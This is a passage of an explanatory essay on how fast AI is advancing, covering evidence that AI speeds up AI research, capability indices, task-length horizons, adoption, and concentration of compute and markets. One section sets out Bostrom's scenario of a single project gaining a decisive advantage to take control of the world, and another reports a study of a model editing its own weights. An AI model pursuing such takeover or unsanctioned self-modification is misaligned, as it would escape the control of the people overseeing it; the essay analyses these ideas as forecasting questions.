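The third objection is that ideas get harder to find. This effect is already part of r, and it does not by itself imply that r is below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that maintaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Effort had doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, which corresponds to an r of about 5.

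AI may nevertheless run out of ideas it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The agent's early results would be impressive but would then fall off, unless a better model could reach higher.

### Is AI speeding up AI research in 2026?

The companies' own figures all suggest growing use of AI in research. Anthropic says that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, and that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated that this increase would make researchers more than twice as productive if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

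OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Ramez Naam saw less progress in September, when he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but those results may not cover the same tasks.

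The agents are much better at some parts of the work than others. Without help, they completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. The researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said that people had come up with every central idea. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea had worked well only after the assistant suggested a change.

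OpenAI also scores its models on self-improvement. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), the score rose from 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 57.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or their weights. The score measures how well a model can take part in research, not how much faster the research goes.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth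 in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

METR gave little weight to Anthropic's staff polls, in which employees using the newest model estimated that it sped up their work about 12 times. Individual researchers can save a lot of time without the company's models improving at the same rate.

METR's estimate is also fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests favour tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the results convincing, but notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could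 argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump.

Outsiders cannot check the unreleased results, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. But METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing information. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

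A doubled pace also does not prove that the acceleration sustains itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, progress must keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. METR ruled out *faster* growth in computing power as the cause, but computing power was still growing.

Even small experiments provide little evidence that AI systems' improvements to themselves compound. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making them, but that no study has yet established that improvement reliably accelerates. In November 2026, researchers at six American universities reported that a model had edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's score on mathematics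 problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session started from the original weights, so no improvement built on an earlier one.

If the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, it could soon become extreme. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. However, it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

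## Has AI progress so far been smooth?

AI progress has been smooth on one broad measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that it sped up in 2024. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this step had been improving by about 6 points a year.

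Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores were all within about 2.2 points of a straight line rising 14 points a year. At that rate, 2.2 points is roughly eight weeks of progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, less than two points above an extension of the same line. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year.

Reasoning models brought the closest thing to a jump in this record. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, about 8 points above the trend for the older kind of model. Gaining those 8 points at the old rate would have taken about 16 months, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Progress was faster afterward, as it was after the jump in superconductors.

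The date and size of the speed-up depend on the data. In another Epoch AI analysis, which goes back to December 2021, the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. That is five months before the first reasoning models, but the estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves by fitting each one to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. For three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and another, roughly two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

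Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

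### How steady gains produce a sudden rise

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like puzzles without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at the time scored 0.5 per cent, and less than six months later the best score was 62.7 per cent.

| Model | Capabilities index | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.0 | 0.5% |
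| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 62.7% |

The two steps on the index are similar, at 6.6 and about 5.4 points. On ARC-AGI-3, the first step multiplied the score by 60 and the second doubled it. These ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the set-up the foundation uses for every developer. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, so the set-up alone can change a score by 37 points.

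Tests that require a completely correct answer often produce sudden rises in scores. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes about 1 per cent of such tasks. At 90 per cent per step it completes 12 per cent, at 95 per cent it completes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the model had suddenly learned to do the task.

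Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, almost always failed at three-digit addition, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

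Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring made abilities appear to emerge suddenly. In a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size.

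This explains many of the sudden rises, but they still matter. A bookkeeper has little use for a total with one wrong digit. A smooth measure also gives useful warning only if people know what level each ability requires.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests that AI abilities often don't improve smoothly. It reports log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. OpenAI says nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level. It expects more abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

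Small changes in this number matter because they compound over each token. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the model assigns a typical 100-token passage about 10 billion times the probability it did before (e^(100 × 0.23)).

Log-perplexity itself has not fallen steadily. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one. This change is much sharper than any in the capabilities index, but the estimate rests on 13 models from one company, tested on that company's own code. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automated research.

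### Chess and image recognition

Deep Blue's chess victory looks less sudden in the underlying data. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess ratings from 1984 to 2018, a period that includes the year of the victory.

Chess ratings are designed so that the gap between two players predicts their results. If a program's rating is d points above its opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

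A program rated 400 points below the champion should therefore score about 9 per cent, and one rated 400 points above should score 91 per cent. A program that improved by a steady 50 points a year would take 16 years to get from the first rating to the second. But most people notice only the year the program first wins a match.

The other moment is AlexNet's victory in the 2012 image-recognition contest. The winning error rate had fallen from about 28 per cent in 2010 to 26 in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16. That was roughly four years of progress in one, well short of a ten-year jump. The estimate is weak because it rests on only two earlier contests. AlexNet's larger effect was that other researchers switched to neural networks, which the error rate doesn't measure.

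### Measuring AI by the length of the task

METR's time horizon avoids some problems of pass-or-fail tests by using tasks of many lengths. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve relating success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

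This 50 per cent time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also be much more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than at others. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

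The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 200-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling every 4.6 months.

Other periods give different rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Epoch AI sees a milder change in METR's data, a 40 per cent speed-up in October 2024. All these estimates show fast, fairly regular growth, but they differ on how much it has sped up.

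The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger one.

Even in the larger set, only 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. When a model completes most of those, there are too few failures to locate the point where its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The horizon therefore cannot show whether progress since then has been smooth.

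The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in them might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60. A 30 per cent cut would set the trend back by only two or three months.

Differences between kinds of work are much larger. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR (2026), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at its screen. If horizons double every seven months, this difference amounts to a lag of three to four years. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

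### Crashing waves or rising tides?

METR's curves are steep, so a model that does well on short tasks may fail at most tasks ten times as long. If work in general is like this, better models will take over one band of tasks after another, with little warning for the people who do them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a crashing wave and contrasts it with a rising tide, in which models improve at short and long tasks together.

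They tested the two ideas on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without changes.

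Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 per cent of answers met this standard. About 50 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. Success ranged from 50 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair.

The models' success rate fell surprisingly little as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for tasks that took people ten times as long. In roughly half of the occupational groups, length made no statistically clear difference. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

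The best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent in spring 2024 to just over 70 per cent in summer 2025. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task a model could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Both figures describe the same improvement, though the doubling time makes it sound much faster.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A success rate of 60 per cent has log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and 70 per cent has 0.85. The models therefore gained 0.44 in 15 months, or about 0.029 a month. In the fitted curve, a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by 0.27. A task twice as long lowers them by

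0.27 × log₁₀(2) = 0.27 × 0.301 = 0.081

At 0.029 a month, models make up that loss in about 2.8 months. The published figure is 2.7, and the difference is due to rounding. Each doubling corresponds to only about 2 percentage points of success. If the curve were flat, even the smallest improvement would make the doubling time almost zero. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

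They also calculated the slope of METR's original data, which was four times as steep. The table compares the two, using METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The last row assumes that the slopes and rates stay constant.

| | Mertens and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds for a task ten times as long | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Success on that task if the shorter one is at 60% | 53% | 34% |
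| Doubling time | 2.7 months | about 3 months |
| Time for one task to go from 20% to 80% success | nearly 8 years | about 2 years |

The two doubling times are almost equal, but success on a given task rises about four times as fast in METR's data. Even at that rate, AI takes about two years to go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding, which is quick for a profession but not sudden.

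Mertens and colleagues think the slopes differ mainly because METR's tasks have exact answers, while office work often has many acceptable ones. Errors in workers' estimates of how long the tasks took would also flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible.

The task format may explain more of the flat curve. Each task description had to include all the necessary information in about 150 words, and the models could write no more than 700. A worker might spend three days on a report because it involves finding documents, asking colleagues and correcting earlier mistakes. The models didn't have to do most of that. The flat curve is good evidence about written answers to self-contained questions, but weaker evidence about long projects.

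The sample also favours AI. GPT-4 screened the official list and kept only tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of the time the task takes, which excluded more than a third of the list. The newest models in the study are from August 2025, so the results don't cover 2026. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's own warning that the success rates are not the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

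### Has use kept pace with ability?

*Lab vs. Life* sets out Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting the use of AI to lag far behind its abilities. Tests reward what AI does best, so they exaggerate its usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge and reveals little about the ability to practise law. Models can also fail in new settings. A sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. And much of what workers know about their jobs is secret or unwritten, so models cannot easily learn it.

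One common reply is that AI is more flexible than earlier technologies and can adapt to a job without much reorganisation. Another is that new companies, or countries with few rules, could adopt it quickly and force others to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that laws, liability and customers' fears would slow even these early adopters.

They also question the claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer. About 40 per cent of American adults used it within two years of the first popular product, while PCs took three years to reach 20 per cent. But a PC cost far more than a free chatbot, and these figures don't measure how much people used either one.

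ChatGPT has many users, but on average they don't use it heavily. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 900 million in February 2026. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent about 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four per user per day.

Companies have moved more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would use AI in about five years. The survey counts a small shop and a large bank equally, so it is weak evidence of how many workers use AI or how much they rely on it.

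Software development should be the easiest case for rapid adoption, because the tools are good and programmers are used to new ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At those rates, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved existing products or may lead to later releases. But programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it.

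## Is AI ending up in a few hands or many?

Nick Bostrom and the engineer Eric Drexler worked at the same Oxford research institute but came to nearly opposite conclusions about who would control advanced AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first project to build a machine far more capable than people could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world and keep it. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world in which people get equally powerful results from many specialised AI services, with no single machine in charge.

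### What each outcome requires

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before any rival starts. If it lasts decades, rivals have time to catch up, and several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Past races between states suggest head starts of a few months to a few years. The United States put a satellite into orbit four months after the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. A takeoff of a few months could therefore involve one project or several.

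A long lead may not be enough to keep a technology in one country's hands. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but it did not use that time to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom responds that a superintelligent machine might not share the doubts, moral limits and internal disagreements that hold governments back.

A leader would also have to stop rivals from copying its models. A rival that stole a model's trained parameters would match that model at once, if it had enough chips to run it. The leader would also have to hide its progress, or at least its intentions, until other companies and governments could no longer respond. Such secrecy is difficult for a project that rents its data centres from competitors.

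Drexler's outcome doesn't depend on anyone's head start. He points out that AI research is a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, training models and testing them, and that separate services could automate each one. Advances in AI could then quickly speed up further research without any machine that improves itself. A translation service needs no goal beyond the translation, and people can use one service to check another. But this outcome requires that dividing the work doesn't reduce performance much. If one general system does every job better and more cheaply, buyers will choose it.

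His argument is mainly about kinds of AI, and one company could still own all the services. Many companies would supply them only if rivals could copy each service or work out the methods themselves, which secrecy would make harder.

### General models and varied products

So far, general AI systems have mostly replaced specialised ones. In the mid-2010s, developers usually built separate systems to translate text, recognise speech or answer questions. OpenAI now offers one model for software engineering, web browsing, cybersecurity, science and office work, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford called this trend homogenisation in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), and warned that products built on a general model inherit its defects.

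AI designs have consolidated more than AI models. The transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, also underlies much of the best AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But the transformer that chooses posts for an Instagram feed is a separate model that Meta trained for that purpose. Outside estimates from mid-2025 put recommendation systems at about half of Meta's use of AI computing power, so specialised AI remains a large business.

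Products built on general models have multiplied. OpenAI said that users had made more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT by January 2024. Like Drexler's services, each version has a limited job, but they all depend on one supplier, which can change or withdraw the underlying model.

### How long does a lead last?

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months.

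The count somewhat overstates the turnover among companies. In Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) each beat the one before. In April, OpenAI beat its own model with GPT-5.5 Pro. The first four scores span only 4.3 points, and each has an uncertainty range more than 10 points wide, so some changes of lead may be measurement error. Very few companies have held the lead, though none has kept it for long. The top two models in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

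Open-weight models are evidence that AI is spreading more widely. From January to about May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. The lag may be somewhat longer, since the frontier usually advances 14 points a year and would take nearly seven months to gain 8. In April, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

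Followers can also train their models with much less computing power. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. One possible reason is that a follower already knows which results are achievable. It can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

These short leads would tell us little about a period of strong research feedback. Suppose a developer's progress becomes k times as fast once its model passes a certain level, and its nearest rival reaches that level L months later. By then the leader has gained

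k × L months of progress at the old rate

The table applies this to a seven-week lead and a four-month lead.

| Speed of progress after the threshold | Gap from a seven-week lead | Gap from a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 weeks | 8 months |
| 10 times | 16 months | 3.3 years |
| 50 times | 6.7 years | 17 years |

If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, the gap stops growing. If the leader is still accelerating, the gap keeps growing, even though the rival remains only L months behind in calendar time. The first row matches METR's estimate of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and that acceleration is far too small to produce Bostrom's outcome. At the acceleration in the last row, a leader that began four months ahead would achieve a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard, but a leader that began seven weeks ahead would not.

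Secrecy could widen the gap further. Followers can't learn from the answers of a model that its developer keeps private. The index also ranks only models that outsiders can test, so a developer's best internal model may be further ahead than the public scores suggest.

### Who owns the computers, and who uses them?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, about a quarter of the roughly 20 million worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

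These figures give a concentration index of about 1,250 to 1,400, depending on how the remaining 29 per cent is divided. That is below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, and far below the 4,600 for AI chip design. Ownership is consolidating among five large companies.

Ownership of the world's AI chips is much more concentrated by country. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling, although the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Chinese developers made several of the best open-weight models, so a small share of the world's chips has been enough to keep them within months of the frontier.

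The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, a rival that develops its own frontier models. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from another rival, xAI, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

This dependence makes it harder for a renter to gain a decisive lead alone, because its suppliers could refuse to provide more chips. Anthropic lists its reliance on a few cloud providers and suppliers as a risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. Google is in a stronger position because it has both a frontier laboratory and the largest stock of computing power.

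Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading laboratories were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.62 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap widely, so either could have had the most. Together the five were using about 6.1 million. Between 12 and 16 million were probably in operation worldwide, so the five accounted for somewhere between 38 and 51 per cent. Epoch AI thinks their share was probably less than half.

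Their share could rise quickly. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Then

their share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The leading laboratories' share of the industry's computing power would double to 40 per cent in about two and a half years and reach 80 per cent within five. But for that to happen, chip production would have to expand enormously, or everyone else would have to make do with far less computing power. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to slow down in the next few years, take over most of the industry's computing power, or both.

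Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that such spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### Do high spending and revenue mean consolidation?

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Few newcomers could raise such sums, so the spending protects the companies that are already large.

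It does not protect them from each other. In cloud computing, where companies rent out computers and related services, Google's revenue grew by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's by 48 and Amazon's by 39, as TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports. Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4 per cent each, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) with 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*. TelecomTV names another twelve companies with about 1 per cent each. The concentration index is therefore

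26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (2 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,354

Smaller companies share the remaining 12 per cent and add very little. An index of 1,354 corresponds to about 7.4 equal-sized suppliers.

The cloud market has recently become less concentrated. A year earlier, the three leaders had 29, 20 and 13 per cent of it, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and contributed 1,410 to the concentration index. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) gives 28, 21 and 14 per cent for early 2026, a contribution of 1,421. By the third quarter their contribution had fallen to 1,293. The shares are rounded, so these comparisons are slightly uncertain, and only about a third of the market is specifically for AI.

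The decline may not last. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and predicts consolidation. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s also combined heavy investment with fierce competition and ended in a crash.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The latest annualised figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are similar, but both rest on unnamed sources. Anthropic's figure, from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), is for the end of July, and OpenAI's, from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), is for late September. In 2023 OpenAI had no rival of comparable size in language models. The two companies' rapid growth has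 since created competition at the top while widening their lead over smaller developers.

Figures for business use also suggest that concentration has fallen. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32 per cent, OpenAI 25 and Google 20, whereas OpenAI had 50 per cent in 2023. OpenAI's 2023 share alone added 2,500 to the index. The three later shares add 2,049, and the total can't exceed about 2,460 if no other company was larger than Google. The shares match those in a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they may overstate Anthropic's share.

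### Layer by layer

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Concentration index | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design, spring 2026 | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% | about 4,600 | Disputed |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft about 17% | about 1,250–1,400 | Consolidating among five owners |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19% | about 1,350 | Slightly less concentrated |
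| Business use of AI models, 2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25% | about 2,050–2,460 | Less concentrated than in 2023 |

Applications are harder to measure because there are so many kinds. The number of customers who paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, which suggests that many more organisations are building AI into their work. Anthropic's five largest customers still provided about a quarter of its revenue. Developers of general models also compete with some of their customers by selling finished products such as coding assistants.

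Many people can use the strongest models, but their access is not equal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and promised it to paying users within days. That short delay makes little difference, but OpenAI has limited the model's full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. If developers treat more abilities as dangerous, many customers may use the same model while only a few can use all of its abilities.

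Control within a company can be even more concentrated. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* reports that after Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, a single share belonging to its seven co-founders will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes. A separate trust elects most of the board, which limits what the founders can decide with those votes.

Concentration indices also miss links between layers. Google and Amazon both sell computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft and Nvidia made large investment commitments to it in late 2025. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The purchase gives the largest supplier of AI chips control of the place where many developers find alternatives to the big laboratories' models, without changing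 Nvidia's share of AI chips or the number of companies making models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open.

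## Which forecasters of AI have been closest?

In 2021 Christiano, who expected continuous progress, and Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and which would be settled within a few years. They chose whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students.

### The Olympiad forecasts

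Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records both forecasts. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that, in some year from 2022 to 2025, "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". He gave 8 per cent for a gold medal, because a contestant can win gold without solving that problem. Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" to AI winning the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for machines. Its rules required developers to publish their AI beforehand, so he restated his forecast as a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

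In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Math Olympiad, the minimum for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Google DeepMind's result as a success for those who predicted it. A researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* said OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

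The two forecasts had slightly different deadlines. Christiano explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest, not by the end of the year. But he later confirmed that the answer was yes.

His 4 per cent forecast held up better. Both models solved five of the six problems but failed on problem 6, the hardest by his rule. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 the year before, but the hardest problem that year by his rule was problem 3, which the system did not solve.

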